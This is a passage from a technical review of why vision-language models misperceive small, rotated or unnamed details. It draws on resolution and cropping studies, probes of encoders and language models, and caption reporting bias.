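Results on text don't necessarily apply to whole objects, which can still be recognizable when they are too blurred for text to be read. In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested seven models on questions about ordinary objects in photographs, taken from a dataset called GQA. They sorted the questions into five groups by object size, from less than 3% of the image to about half of it or more. All seven models tended to be less accurate on smaller objects. Accuracy varied across the groups by 16.7 points for BLIP-2, but by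 only 7.3 for GPT-4V and 6.4 for Gemini.

The photographs with small objects also had more objects around them, about 19 on average, compared with 15 in the photographs with the largest objects. To separate the possible causes, the team tested five open models on artificial images of numbers on a white background.

To vary sharpness, they shrank the numbers and then enlarged them back to their original size, which blurred them. All five models did much better as the height before enlargement rose from 4 to 8 pixels, then stopped improving. The numbers also became fully legible to people at about 8 pixels.

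To test the effect of size, researchers enlarged 8-pixel-high numbers by up to 5.5 times, which adds no detail. Most of the models still read the larger numbers better. The exception was Qwen-VL-Chat, which had been trained on 25 million examples of text in images and read the small numbers as well as the large ones. Training can therefore make up for small size, at least for printed digits.

The team also tested the effect of clutter by adding up to nine other numbers to the image and asking for one of the numbers by its label. Qwen-VL-Chat's score stayed perfect with digits in font size 12 but fell by 10 points with size 8.

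### What a close-up adds

In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026), Ge, Li and colleagues applied the same idea to photographs and newer models. They shrank each photograph, in the most extreme case to about a seventeenth of its pixels, or a quarter of its width. They then collected the questions that a model got wrong with the shrunken photograph alone but right when it also had a sharp close-up of the relevant region. To avoid counting lucky changes of answer, they excluded questions that the model also got right with a close-up of a random region of the same size.

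The team then tried weaker forms of help on the same questions. The table gives the share of these errors that each form corrected on V\* and ZoomBench, another test of small details. The figures in brackets are for a random region.

| Help given to the model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The region's existing image tokens, repeated | 4% (1%) | 9% (4%) | 8% (1%) |
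| The rest of the shrunken photograph blanked out | 23% (9%) | 38% (15%) | 32% (15%) |
| The region cut from the shrunken photograph, not enlarged | 20% (2%) | 27% (4%) | 21% (2%) |
| The same cut-out, enlarged | 67% (1%) | 65% (2%) | 74% (2%) |

Enlarging the blurry cut-out corrected about two-thirds or more of the errors, although it added no information about the scene. In those cases, the shrunken photograph still contained the detail, but it covered too few image tokens for the model to use. In one example, purple was visible in the shrunken photograph, but the model recognized it only after the same pixels were enlarged.

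"Too few pixels" therefore covers two problems. Sometimes shrinking a photograph destroys the detail, and the model needs the original pixels. Ge and colleagues found this in 23% to 50% of the errors, depending on the test, when the photographs were shrunk to a seventeenth of their pixels, and in 12% to 23% when they were shrunk to a quarter. In the other errors, a simpler form of help was enough.

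Part of a close-up's benefit may come from the hint about where to look. A cut-out that isn't enlarged gives the same hint, but it corrected only 20% to 27% of the errors. Repeating the region's existing tokens corrected even fewer, so directing the language model to information it already has is rarely enough. The tokens for a small object probably contain too little usable detail, although repeated tokens may also be less effective because they are an unfamiliar kind of input.

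Accuracy on questions about objects kept improving until the region was 6 to 12 times its original width, while accuracy on questions about text stopped improving at about 4 times. When any amount of enlargement was allowed, it corrected 68% to 94% of the errors at the smallest image size without adding image detail.

A comparison in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) fits this account. As images got smaller, Llama 3.2 Vision lost accuracy more gradually than Qwen2.5-VL. Llama first enlarges a small image to a fixed size, while Qwen represents it with fewer tokens. But the two models differ in many other ways, so Ge and colleagues' comparison within a single model is stronger evidence.

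Ge and colleagues counted only errors that a close-up corrects, and people had marked the relevant regions in advance. Their percentages therefore don't apply to all of a model's mistakes. Close-ups also caused between 3 and 53 new errors, depending on the model, the test and the image size.

### Position in the picture

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also moved their printed numbers around the image. Qwen-VL-Chat read them almost perfectly in most positions, but its scores in the best and worst positions were 58 points apart. Most of the models had more trouble with numbers on the right side. The team suspects this is because text in the training images is usually near the centre and rarely at the right edge.

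Small shifts in a number's position also affected how well the models read it. Most of them did better when a vertical boundary between two patches cut through the number than when it was inside one patch. This may be because a number that crosses a boundary gets two image tokens instead of one. Horizontal boundaries didn't generally help, perhaps because they cut every digit in half.

*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on V2R-Bench, a much larger test in which software placed objects and arrows at different positions and sizes. The paper reports that models do better near the edges of an image than in the centre. For example, Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion parameters identified the direction of 35.9% of arrows near the edges and 27.2% of those in the centre. Guessing among the eight possible directions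 would give 12.5%.

The evidence for objects is much weaker. LLaVA-1.5 recognized 1.89% of objects near the edges and 1.83% in the centre, while random guessing among the 90 categories would give 1.1%. Even GPT-4o, the best model, recognized only 31.5% when the position varied. These models recognize objects much better in ordinary photographs, so there may be a problem with the test images or the scoring. The paper also reports matching results for two unrelated models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Molmo-7B, on seven of eight robustness scores, which looks like a copying error.

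The two studies also differ on where models are weakest. Some of the models that read numbers did worse near the sides or along the top, not in the centre. Position can clearly affect an answer, but the weak spots seem to depend on the model and the task.

V2R-Bench also found that LLaVA's accuracy fell sharply as objects shrank, and levelled off at its lowest once they filled about 1% of the image. Fan and colleagues compare this threshold to the limit of human eyesight and suggest using it as a guide to when models become unreliable. It shouldn't be treated as a general limit, because an object that size gets about 6 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, but more than 40 tokens when Claude Sonnet 5.5 receives the 4,000-pixel photograph.

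### Current models with larger images and close-ups

Newer models do benefit from larger images. On V\*, the three models Ge and colleagues tested got 48% to 59% right when the photographs were shrunk to a seventeenth of their pixels. At full resolution, the two Qwen models got 79% to 84%. Adding a close-up of the relevant region raised their scores by another 11 to 15 points, even though they had already received every pixel. With a close-up, all three models got 91% to 95%, whatever the size of the main image.

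Vohra and Xu tested seven models from four companies, first with random five-character codes printed on plain grey images. A red ring marked each code, so the models didn't have to search for it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half the codes when the letters were 4.2 pixels high on an image 1,024 pixels wide, but on an image 8,000 pixels wide the letters had to be 12.0 pixels high.

Claude's two resolution settings can be compared to test directly whether shrinking is responsible. On these large images, the higher setting keeps 1.74 times as many pixels along each side, so if it is, the smallest readable letters should be 1.74 times as high at the lower setting. The measured ratios on the 8,000-pixel image were 1.73 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5. On a 4,096-pixel image, both were about 1.55, lower than predicted.

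Shrinking the images can't fully explain Qwen3.8-27B's results. The service that runs it leaves images up to 4,096 pixels wide at full size, yet the smallest letters the model could read were 5.4 pixels on the smallest image and 9.0 pixels on the 4,096-pixel one. The larger image alone made letters of the same size harder to read.

Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in real photographs from V\* and two other collections. They compared sending the whole photograph with sending a smaller overview plus four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. Tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, largely because the service had rejected the biggest photographs when they were sent whole, and each rejection counted as a wrong answer.

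In another version of the test, the model first saw the whole photograph and chose a region to enlarge, and the software then sent an enlarged view of that region along with the overview. This worked at least as well as tiles on Gemini and came within 2.5 points of them on Claude, with about 40% of the image tokens. Current models can therefore often locate a detail that they can't yet make out. This result is better evidence of that ability than the attention ratios are.

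Knowing when to zoom is harder. Vohra and Xu tried a rule that calculates in advance whether a detail 16 pixels high would stay readable after resizing, and zooms only if it wouldn't. With Claude and Gemini, the rule missed most of the improvement that tiles gave. Many of the details may have been smaller than 16 pixels, or enlargement may have helped even with details that stayed readable after resizing, as it did in Ge and colleagues' experiment.

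Claude's uncertainty was a better signal. Using tiles only after Claude gave an unsure answer came within 1.4 points of using them every time. This approach is less promising for Gemini. When a detail was lost, both companies' models answered about half the time that they couldn't tell, but Gemini gave a confident wrong answer 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude.

### Errors on large, sharp objects

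Too few pixels or image tokens can explain why a model misreads a distant sign, but not why GPT-5 confuses a photograph turned 90 degrees with one turned 270 degrees, since that task involves the whole picture rather than a small part of it. Higher resolution didn't improve the CLIP-type encoders' scores on orientation or help GPT-5.2 tell what a man was looking at. Models also said that missing parts were visible, although they could usually see those parts at the same size in the original images. GPT-5 missed some unexpected objects even when they were large.

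The text experiment shows the same limit. GPT-4o scored only 69.2% on answers that filled at least 5% of the image, and the close-up raised this by 2.5 points. Few of the remaining errors can be due to size. Some may be due to wording, because the scoring compares each answer with what people wrote.

*OddGridBench* (2026), which tests whether a model can find the one item in a grid that differs from the rest, gives a similar result for drawn images. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 47% to 57% when the cells grew from 50 to 100 pixels, but did not improve further at 150. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 31% at 50 pixels to 35% at 100 and 39% at 150. *Res-Bench* (2025) also found that resolution strongly affects some tasks and barely affects others.

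The cropping studies mostly test text, colour, number and relative position, so they are weak evidence about facing direction. Enlarging a distant dog may well help a model see which way it is facing, but a dog that fills a quarter of the photograph has 144 image tokens even in LLaVA-1.5. If the model still gets the direction wrong, the cause is more likely to be what the encoder retains or how the language model uses it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) argues that models already encode the relevant visual facts correctly but fail to use them properly, so a higher resolution would strengthen the encoding without correcting the answer.

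## Measurements inside the model

A wrong answer alone can't show whether the encoder dropped a detail or the language model failed to use it. With open models, researchers can examine the internal values at each stage between the photograph and the answer and check whether the detail is still present.

### How a linear probe works

To find out whether an encoder's output contains facing direction, researchers would collect photographs of dogs and label each one "left" or "right". They would run every photograph through the encoder, which stays unchanged, and record the list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on that comes out. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

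s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b

A positive s counts as "right" and a negative s as "left". Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the sign of s matches the label for most of the photographs. The researchers then test the probe on photographs they kept out of training. If it labels 95% of these correctly, where guessing would get 50%, the encoder's output separates left from right in photographs of this kind.

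Probes are deliberately this simple. The photograph's pixels also contain the dog's direction, so finding that information somewhere in the encoder's output means little. A weighted sum can't compute much, so if it recovers the direction, the encoder has probably done most of the computation needed to find it, and a language model could in principle use the result too.

A probe's success doesn't prove that the VLM uses the information the probe finds. The probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with the label. For example, editing traces in the images may have helped the probe of Qwen3-VL-8B detect missing parts. The result applies only to images like those in the test. If every photograph shows the same dog, the probe may have learned something that is true only of that dog.

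The risk is greatest when the encoder's list has more numbers than there are training photographs. Some set of weights will then almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. One safeguard is to train a second probe on shuffled labels and check that it fails on new photographs.

A failed probe is hard to interpret as well, because the information may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

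### Reading rotation from four open models

Tong and colleagues and the DORI paper had both suggested that image encoders cause orientation errors. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper, 2026) tested this for in-plane rotation on LLaVA-OneVision, which uses the SigLIP encoder; Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has its own; and LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, which use CLIP.

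For the first two models, which can compare two images, the team rotated six photographs in one-degree steps and cropped away the blank corners. Three more sets showed an object rotated against a fixed background, such as a koala on a beach. Each set had 180 images. For the two CLIP models, the team pasted a round cut-out of a dog, a lizard or a train onto another photograph and rotated it through a full circle, giving 360 images at each of three sizes.

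An angle is awkward to predict directly, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same rotation but far apart as numbers. The team therefore trained one probe to predict the sine of the angle and another to predict the cosine. Both used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

sum of (y − w·x − b)² + α|w|²

Here y is the correct sine or cosine for an image, and w·x + b is the probe's prediction. The first part penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes large weights, which helps keep the probe from memorizing the training images. The team trained on 80% of each set and tested on the rest.

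The average error on any set was at most 2.3 degrees for LLaVA-OneVision, 2.9 for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.1 for the CLIP models.

The models' own answers were far worse. When Gopinath and colleagues asked how far the dog photograph had been turned, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90" for 149 of the 180 images and Qwen2.5-VL for 142. On the 72 test images of a dog pasted onto a beach, LLaVA-1.5 gave 58 usable angles, of which 16 were within 45 degrees of the correct one. LLaVA-1.6 gave 51 usable angles, of which 17 were that close. Random angles would be that close about a quarter of the time, so neither model did much better than guessing.

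### What the rotation probes prove

Gopinath and colleagues conclude that the encoders preserve orientation and that the errors must arise elsewhere. The probes do rule out the strongest version of the encoder explanation, that the encoders discard rotation altogether. An encoder that did so would produce nearly the same numbers at every angle, and no probe could have recovered the rotation from them.

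But the team trained a new probe for each set of images, and each set contained only rotations of one picture. A probe had 144 or 288 training images, and between about 500,000 and 3.4 million numbers described each one. When the rotations were one degree apart and a random fifth of the images was set aside for testing, about 96% of the test images had a neighbour one degree away in the training set. Picking the most similar training image might therefore have given an error of about one degree. The small errors show that an encoder's output changes steadily as one picture turns, but not that a 37-degree turn looks similar in the output for a dog and for a train. For a language model, answering questions about any photograph requires something like this.

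An experiment in the paper's supplement shows that the probes could fail outside the conditions they were trained on. The team placed the dog, lizard and train on patterned backgrounds and trained probes on images in which only the object turned. The error on new angles was 1 to 2 degrees. When the team turned the background too, or turned it instead of the object, the error rose to between 60 and 97 degrees. Random answers would have an average error of 90 degrees.

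Probes trained with both the object and the background turning did much better. Their error was between 1.3 and 3.9 degrees on new patterns of lines, so they still worked when the background changed. However, the object was the same one as in training.

Gopinath and colleagues also suggest a possible reason why the models don't use the information. They took the encoder's output for one rotation of a picture and gradually replaced its numbers with those for a 9-degree rotation, until the probe's prediction changed to 9 degrees. This took at least 540,000 replacements for LLaVA-OneVision, 128,000 for Qwen2.5-VL, 20,000 for LLaVA-1.5 and 16,000 for LLaVA-1.6. Information spread over so many numbers may be hard for a language model to learn to use, although the researchers say they can't confirm this.

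Part of the spread may come from the probe itself. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so if two numbers always rise and fall together, it gives each a weight of ½ (a penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½) rather than giving one of them a weight of 1 (a penalty of 1). It therefore divides its weights among many numbers even where a few would be enough.

The study also did not measure facing direction, so its result is more relevant to RotBench than to DORI's questions about which way an object's front points.

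### A contrary conclusion from odd-one-out pictures

According to Gopinath and colleagues, *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that the encoder's information isn't discriminative enough to separate a tilted object clearly from its neighbours.

SalBench, a test by Dahou and colleagues, contains 2,001 photographs and 2,514 drawn grids, each showing similar objects with one that stands out. The model has to name the features that make that object different, such as colour, size or orientation. The answers are scored with F1, which is high only if a model names most of the correct features and few wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 47.6% on the photographs and 89.2% on the drawings, and Claude Sonnet scored 48.2% and 86.7%. Drawing a red box around the odd object raised Claude's score on the photographs to 53.9% but lowered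 GPT-4o's to 42.6%, so finding the object doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty.

Scores like these measure whole models, so they can't by themselves locate a fault in the encoder. They also depend only weakly on orientation, which distinguishes the odd object in only 8% of the photographs. The photographs are also harder to score well on than the drawings for a reason unrelated to vision. An object in a photograph can differ in several features at once, while each drawing has a single correct answer.

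The two conclusions are compatible in any case, because an encoder's output can change steadily as a single picture is rotated without making one tilted bottle stand out among twenty upright ones.

### Whole models compared with their encoders

Most of the direct tests of encoders in *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) needed no training, which avoided the problem of a probe that learns one picture. In one task, the first photograph has a dot on part of an object, such as an animal's left leg, and the second has four dots on a similar object. The correct answer is the dot on the same part. To test the encoder directly, the researchers compared its numbers for the patch under the first dot with those for the patches under the other four, and chose the most similar. The full VLM received both photographs and had to answer with a letter.

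The team tested four encoders in VLMs that used the same language model, Vicuna. These are the results for CLIP:

| Task | Images | Guessing | Encoder tested directly | Full VLM | Full VLM, blank image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the same part on another object | Photographs | 25% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Find a part with the same function | Photographs | 25% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
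| Find the same point in another view of a scene | Photographs | 25% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Which of two objects is closer? | Mainly photographs | 50% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Which image shows a different object? | Renders and other images | 25% to 33% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |
| Which picture has the same art style? | Paintings | 50% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |

On the first four tasks, the VLM did about as well or better with a blank image than with the real ones. Its encoder's output was clearly useful for three of these tasks, so the VLM was making little or no use of information it had. The researchers trained a small network to read the encoder's output for only one task, the depth task, which involves judging which object is closer.

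The contrast is even sharper for DINOv2, the encoder trained without captions, which found the same point in another view 81.9% of the time when tested directly and 17.0% of the time as part of a VLM. It was the best of the four encoders on five of the six tasks but didn't produce the best VLM on any of them, so a VLM's score doesn't reliably show what its encoder can detect.

The comparison somewhat favours the direct test. The researchers supplied the exact positions of the dots and the rule for comparing them, while the VLM had to find the dots, read their letters and work out what to compare. Scores below 25% also suggest that it often defaulted to one letter. But a similar gap appeared in InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose makers had trained the encoders together with the rest of the model.

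Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information is lost. They repeated four of the direct tests on the connector's output and on the layers of the language model. Accuracy stayed steady through almost all of them but sometimes dropped sharply in the last layer. They also inserted up to ten trainable tokens into the prompt and trained them on 1,000 examples of each task. This helped only slightly, so misunderstood instructions were probably not the main cause of the errors.

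Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy the most. It also did the most to correct the model's preference for certain answer letters. On the task about the same part, the original model would have had to change the letter in 33.7% of its answers to choose each letter as often as it was correct. Fine-tuning the language model reduced this share to 7.8%, while fine-tuning the encoder raised it to 39.3%.

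### When the language model makes up for the encoder

One component can learn to compensate for another, so the component that is easiest to improve isn't necessarily the one at fault. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) showed this compensation in LLaVA-1.5 and two similar models, all with CLIP encoders. They used 567 photographs of animals and people in which the parts, such as ears and tails, were already outlined.

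Logit Lens takes the language model's internal numbers for one image patch and applies the step that normally turns such numbers into the next word. If "ear" ranks near the top for a patch on a cat's ear, the model has identified the part. The score is 1 − log(rank)/log(vocabulary size). The three main models averaged about 80% or higher. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word pieces, a score of 80% means the right word ranks about eighth.

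The researchers then stopped the patches of each part from receiving information from the rest of the picture. Blocking this information only in the language model lowered the score slightly, so the encoder had already supplied most of what the patches needed. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model lowered the score a lot, but when the researchers blocked it only in the encoder, the language model recovered much of the loss.

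So a language model can rebuild detail that the encoder failed to work out, if the clues are still spread across the patches. This weakens Fu and colleagues' argument from fine-tuning, because a language model that improves with training may be learning to repair poor encoder output. Their direct tests don't have this weakness. Takishita and colleagues examined only parts that were present, so the high scores they report don't show that these models would notice a missing part.

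### Recognition, counting and position

*Response Wide Shut?* follows the same information through three stages with trained probes. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained them on the output of the encoder and of the connector, and compared them with the model's written answers. They also trained control probes on shuffled labels. The table shows LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters:

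| Task | Images | Guessing | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Written answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common objects | Photographs | 6.6% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | Photographs | 6.6% | 91.9% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | Photographs | 6.6% | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | Computer-made | 25% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | Computer-made | 25% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

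The probes for dogs and birds had to work on photographs of different animals, unlike the rotation probes, so they give much better evidence of information that holds across pictures. The drop from 91.9% to 19.9% on breeds must arise after the encoder. A larger language model reduces the drop but doesn't remove it. In LLaVA-NEXT, the accuracy of written answers about breeds rose from 31.0% to 49.4% when the language model grew from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, while the encoder probe stayed at about 90%.

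The probes had an advantage because their training included the name of each breed. LLaVA-1.5 had to match a dog's appearance to a breed name by itself, and only 0.17% of its fine-tuning examples were about dog breeds. Its low score may therefore reflect not knowing which name goes with which appearance more than a general inability to use the encoder's output.

Position is the exception in the table, since the written answers were more accurate than the probes. The encoder's output must contain more about position than the probes could extract, because the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 answered 74.0% of these questions correctly and all its information about the picture comes from the encoder. The language model alone scored 25.6% without a picture, so it couldn't have guessed the answers from its training. These results contradict Chandhok and colleagues' own conclusion that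 the encoder loses information about how objects are arranged.

The probes probably scored low because the researchers averaged the numbers for all the patches before training the probes, which blurs the information about what was where. LLaVA-1.5 showed a similar loss when it had to tell left from right using only CLIP's summary of the whole image.

Another comparison, *Blinded by Language*, partly conflicts with this finding on counting. It reports that VLMs are considerably better than their own encoders at counting and at relations between objects, but 10% to 15% less accurate at recognizing objects. It attributes part of the recognition gap to how researchers score written answers, which lose points for wrong formats and misunderstood instructions as well as for poor vision.

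### Attention to the right region in wrong answers

In the cropping experiments, open models directed extra attention to the right text even when they misread it. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. They used VisualCOT, a collection of questions about images on which people have marked the region containing the answer, and compared attention inside and outside that region at each layer of the language model.

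Early layers attended mostly to the words of the question. In the researchers' examples, layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention, while layers 16 to 26 concentrated on a few image patches, mostly in the marked region. Across the collection, deeper layers gave the marked region more attention than the rest of the image, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

The team used this to highlight the relevant region automatically. They first used about 100 examples to measure which layers' attention best matched the marked regions, and kept the top 10% of layers. For a new question, the software averages those layers' attention, removes isolated peaks more than ten times as high as every neighbour, smooths the result and uses it to emphasize part of the picture. The model then answers from the altered picture. This improved accuracy in all four model families without any training.

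Liu and colleagues go too far in taking the attention as proof that the models perceived the evidence. If the encoder produced the same numbers for a left-facing and a right-facing dog, the model could attend to the dog and still have to guess which way it faced. The gains from highlighting are better evidence that the models had more information than they used, although emphasizing a region also changes the numbers the encoder produces for it.

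### Details with and without a name

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose in *VLMs Need Words* that language models leave visual information unused because they turn what is in the picture into words and compare the words. This works for a bicycle's pedal but not for the place where two tubes of its frame meet, which has no common name.

The researchers returned to the task of finding the same part on another object, using photographs from the collection that Fu and colleagues had used. They divided 23,154 questions by whether the part had a well-known name. They also made their own images of familiar shapes, invented squiggles, celebrities and unknown faces. For the last column of the table, they compared the language model's internal numbers for the marked regions, without asking it for an answer. All the results are for Qwen3-VL-8B, and guessing would score 25%.

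| What the model had to match | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning | Internal numbers compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named parts in photographs | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed parts in photographs | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Invented shapes | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities' faces | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

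For named parts, the best answers, which were given after reasoning, scored 3.3 points below the internal comparison, a far smaller gap than in most of the older models' results. For unnamed parts, the gap was 13.7 points. Harder images explain only part of the drop in the answers, because the internal comparison fell by 7 points from named to unnamed parts while the answers fell by 17.4.

Reasoning in words helped with named parts but lowered accuracy by 19.4 points on invented squiggles. The models' descriptions of the squiggles were often wrong, and the models then relied on them. Logit Lens, which finds the words nearest to a model's internal representation at each layer, showed a similar difference. The nearest words for a star changed from "triangle" to "pointed" to "star" across the layers, while nothing so definite emerged for the squiggles.

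Shahgir and colleagues then taught models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes, which improved the models' matching. Training the models on the matching task improved it more, without making the shapes easier for them to name, so a model can also learn to compare images directly.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model. InternVL3.5-2B had a larger gap for named parts than for unnamed ones, and Qwen3-VL-8B had almost the same gap for celebrities (7.6 points) as for unknown faces (8.4). The internal comparison uses whichever layer scored best, so its scores are slightly higher than they would be if the layer had to be chosen in advance.

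A lack of names can't fully explain mistakes about facing direction, because "left" and "right" are among the most common words. It better explains mistakes about missing parts. A kettle without a spout has no special name, and a model that reduces the picture to "kettle" loses the detail the question is about.

### How much of the encoder explanation survives

In the open models in these studies, information about breeds, counts and the relative position of objects reaches the language model in a form that either a probe or the model itself can use. Information about rotation also reaches it, at least in the sense that the values it receives change with the angle. It is therefore no longer plausible that the encoders discard most of the details that these models get wrong.

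Encoders still cause part of the loss in some tasks. When Fu and colleagues tested CLIP directly, it found the same part on another object only 38.4% of the time, so on that measure most of the errors were present before the language model was involved. DINOv2 scored 53.6% on the same photographs, so an encoder can extract more from them than CLIP did. A language model might get more out of CLIP's output than a simple comparison does, but it would first have to make up the gap between CLIP and DINOv2.

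The encoder explanation remains most plausible for facing direction. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024), El Banani, Raj and colleagues found that CLIP did very poorly on probes of three-dimensional structure. Encoders in general could match the parts of an object across small changes of viewpoint, but they did very poorly across large ones and had trouble with the object's overall pose. An encoder could therefore recognize a dog's nose and tail but still represent poorly which way the dog is facing.

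None of the studies in this section trained a probe on the facing direction of many different objects. A good test would train a probe on some objects, such as dogs and cars, and test it on others, such as chairs and birds. It would include a mirrored copy of every photograph so that the probe couldn't use the background to guess the direction, and it would keep the patches separate instead of averaging them. If the probe succeeded on the new objects while the VLM failed, the problem would be after the encoder. If several kinds of probe failed, the encoder would be the more likely cause.

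Even then, the result would apply only to the models tested. Most of the evidence here comes from LLaVA and other open models of 2023 and 2024 with CLIP-type encoders, and the newest model with detailed results is from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 generation. Outside researchers can't read the internal numbers of GPT, Claude or Gemini because the companies don't release them. They can only change the picture or the question and compare the answers, so they can't tell whether an error begins in the encoder or after it.

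## Training data and the effect of added training

People who write captions usually leave out what anyone can see in the picture. A dog's owner may write "Rex on holiday" but will rarely add that Rex is facing left. This habit, known as reporting bias, could cause even a model with a good encoder to miss which way a dog is facing, because the model would have few chances to learn which words go with which view.

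Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for reporting bias in statements about where things are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happens before or after. They explain the bias with the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. "A cat and a dog" is normally enough, and "a cat left of a dog" would make readers wonder why the position matters and whose left the writer means.

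### How rarely captions mention position

The team searched the training text of several open models for keywords. For position, these were "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". Many hits were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so they read 100 hits of each kind from each collection and estimated how many described the picture. The table gives these estimates and, in brackets, the share of texts that contain a keyword.

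| Training text | Position | Number | Absence | Before or after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B (captions from the web) | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1.7% (8.8%) | 0.1% (0.8%) | 0.2% (0.9%) |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7% (3.7%) | 10.4% (10.8%) | 0.1% (0.2%) | 0.1% (0.2%) |
| LLaVA-1.5's training data | 4.7% (5.8%) | 6.0% (12.4%) | 1.4% (5.2%) | 0.6% (1.7%) |
| Molmo's training data | 2.2% (3.3%) | 16.8% (28.8%) | 3.2% (6.0%) | 0.3% (2.9%) |

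For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The search didn't include "behind" or "next to", so mentions of position are somewhat more common than the table shows. They are rare in LAION but not absent, since 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million.

CLIP may learn little even from those two million captions. Kamath and colleagues point out that captions usually name the main objects before giving their positions, and in CLIP's training the objects are often enough to match a caption to its image.

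### More data, larger models and more languages

The team then tested models on all four skills with multiple-choice questions, except that VLMs answered the counting questions with a number. The position test has 412 photographs of two household objects, with one on, under, to the left of or to the right of the other. People answered every question correctly.

| Model | Position | Number | Absence | Before or after |
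| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Smallest CLIP-type encoder | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| Largest CLIP-type encoder | 28.4% | 59.0% | 12.7% | 52.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.6% | 47.3% | 33.4% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.3% | 85.8% | 56.1% | 84.0% |
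| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

Kamath and colleagues report that ten open models scored 54 points below people on average. Six of the ten are CLIP-type encoders without a language model. The four VLMs, two versions each of LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, scored about 40 points below people.

To see whether scale helps, the researchers compared 32 CLIP-type models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion captioned images. With more computation, the models did not improve on position or on before and after, and improved only slightly on absence. They did improve on counting, but the researchers estimate that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

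These results apply to CLIP-type encoders, and VLMs behaved differently. LLaVA-1.5 gained 24 points on position when its language model grew from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. Qwen2-VL and o1, both from 2024, almost solved the position test. Their makers haven't published the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether more captions about position were the reason. The share of such captions doesn't predict the scores very well. Molmo's data contain fewer than LLaVA-1.5's, yet Molmo did much better. Kamath and colleagues note that Molmo also learned from the coordinates of objects, which a word search can't count.

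A small CLIP-type model trained on translated captions from other languages as well as English scored 27.4% on position, compared with 30.6% for the English-only version. The team concludes that speakers of all languages leave out the same things, but both scores are close to guessing, and this is a single pair of models. On counting, the English-only model scored 43.4% and the multilingual one 23.3%. This larger gap may have another cause, because the counting questions come from LAION's English captions, which the English-only model had seen in training.

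### Asking annotators to mention more

If people leave out position because nobody needs it, they should include it when asked. Kamath and colleagues paid annotators to caption 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Under COCO's instructions, which don't ask for position, 8 captions mentioned it. The instructions used for LLaVA-1.5's and Molmo's data do ask for it, and under those 17 and 21 captions mentioned it. Only the team's own instructions asked for all four kinds of statement. Under those, annotators wrote 52 captions that mentioned something absent and 44 that mentioned what came before or after, compared with 2 of each under COCO's instructions.

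When annotators had to write at least 50 words, they mentioned position and number about twice as often, but still never mentioned absence or time. They would therefore probably need to be asked explicitly to mention facing direction too.

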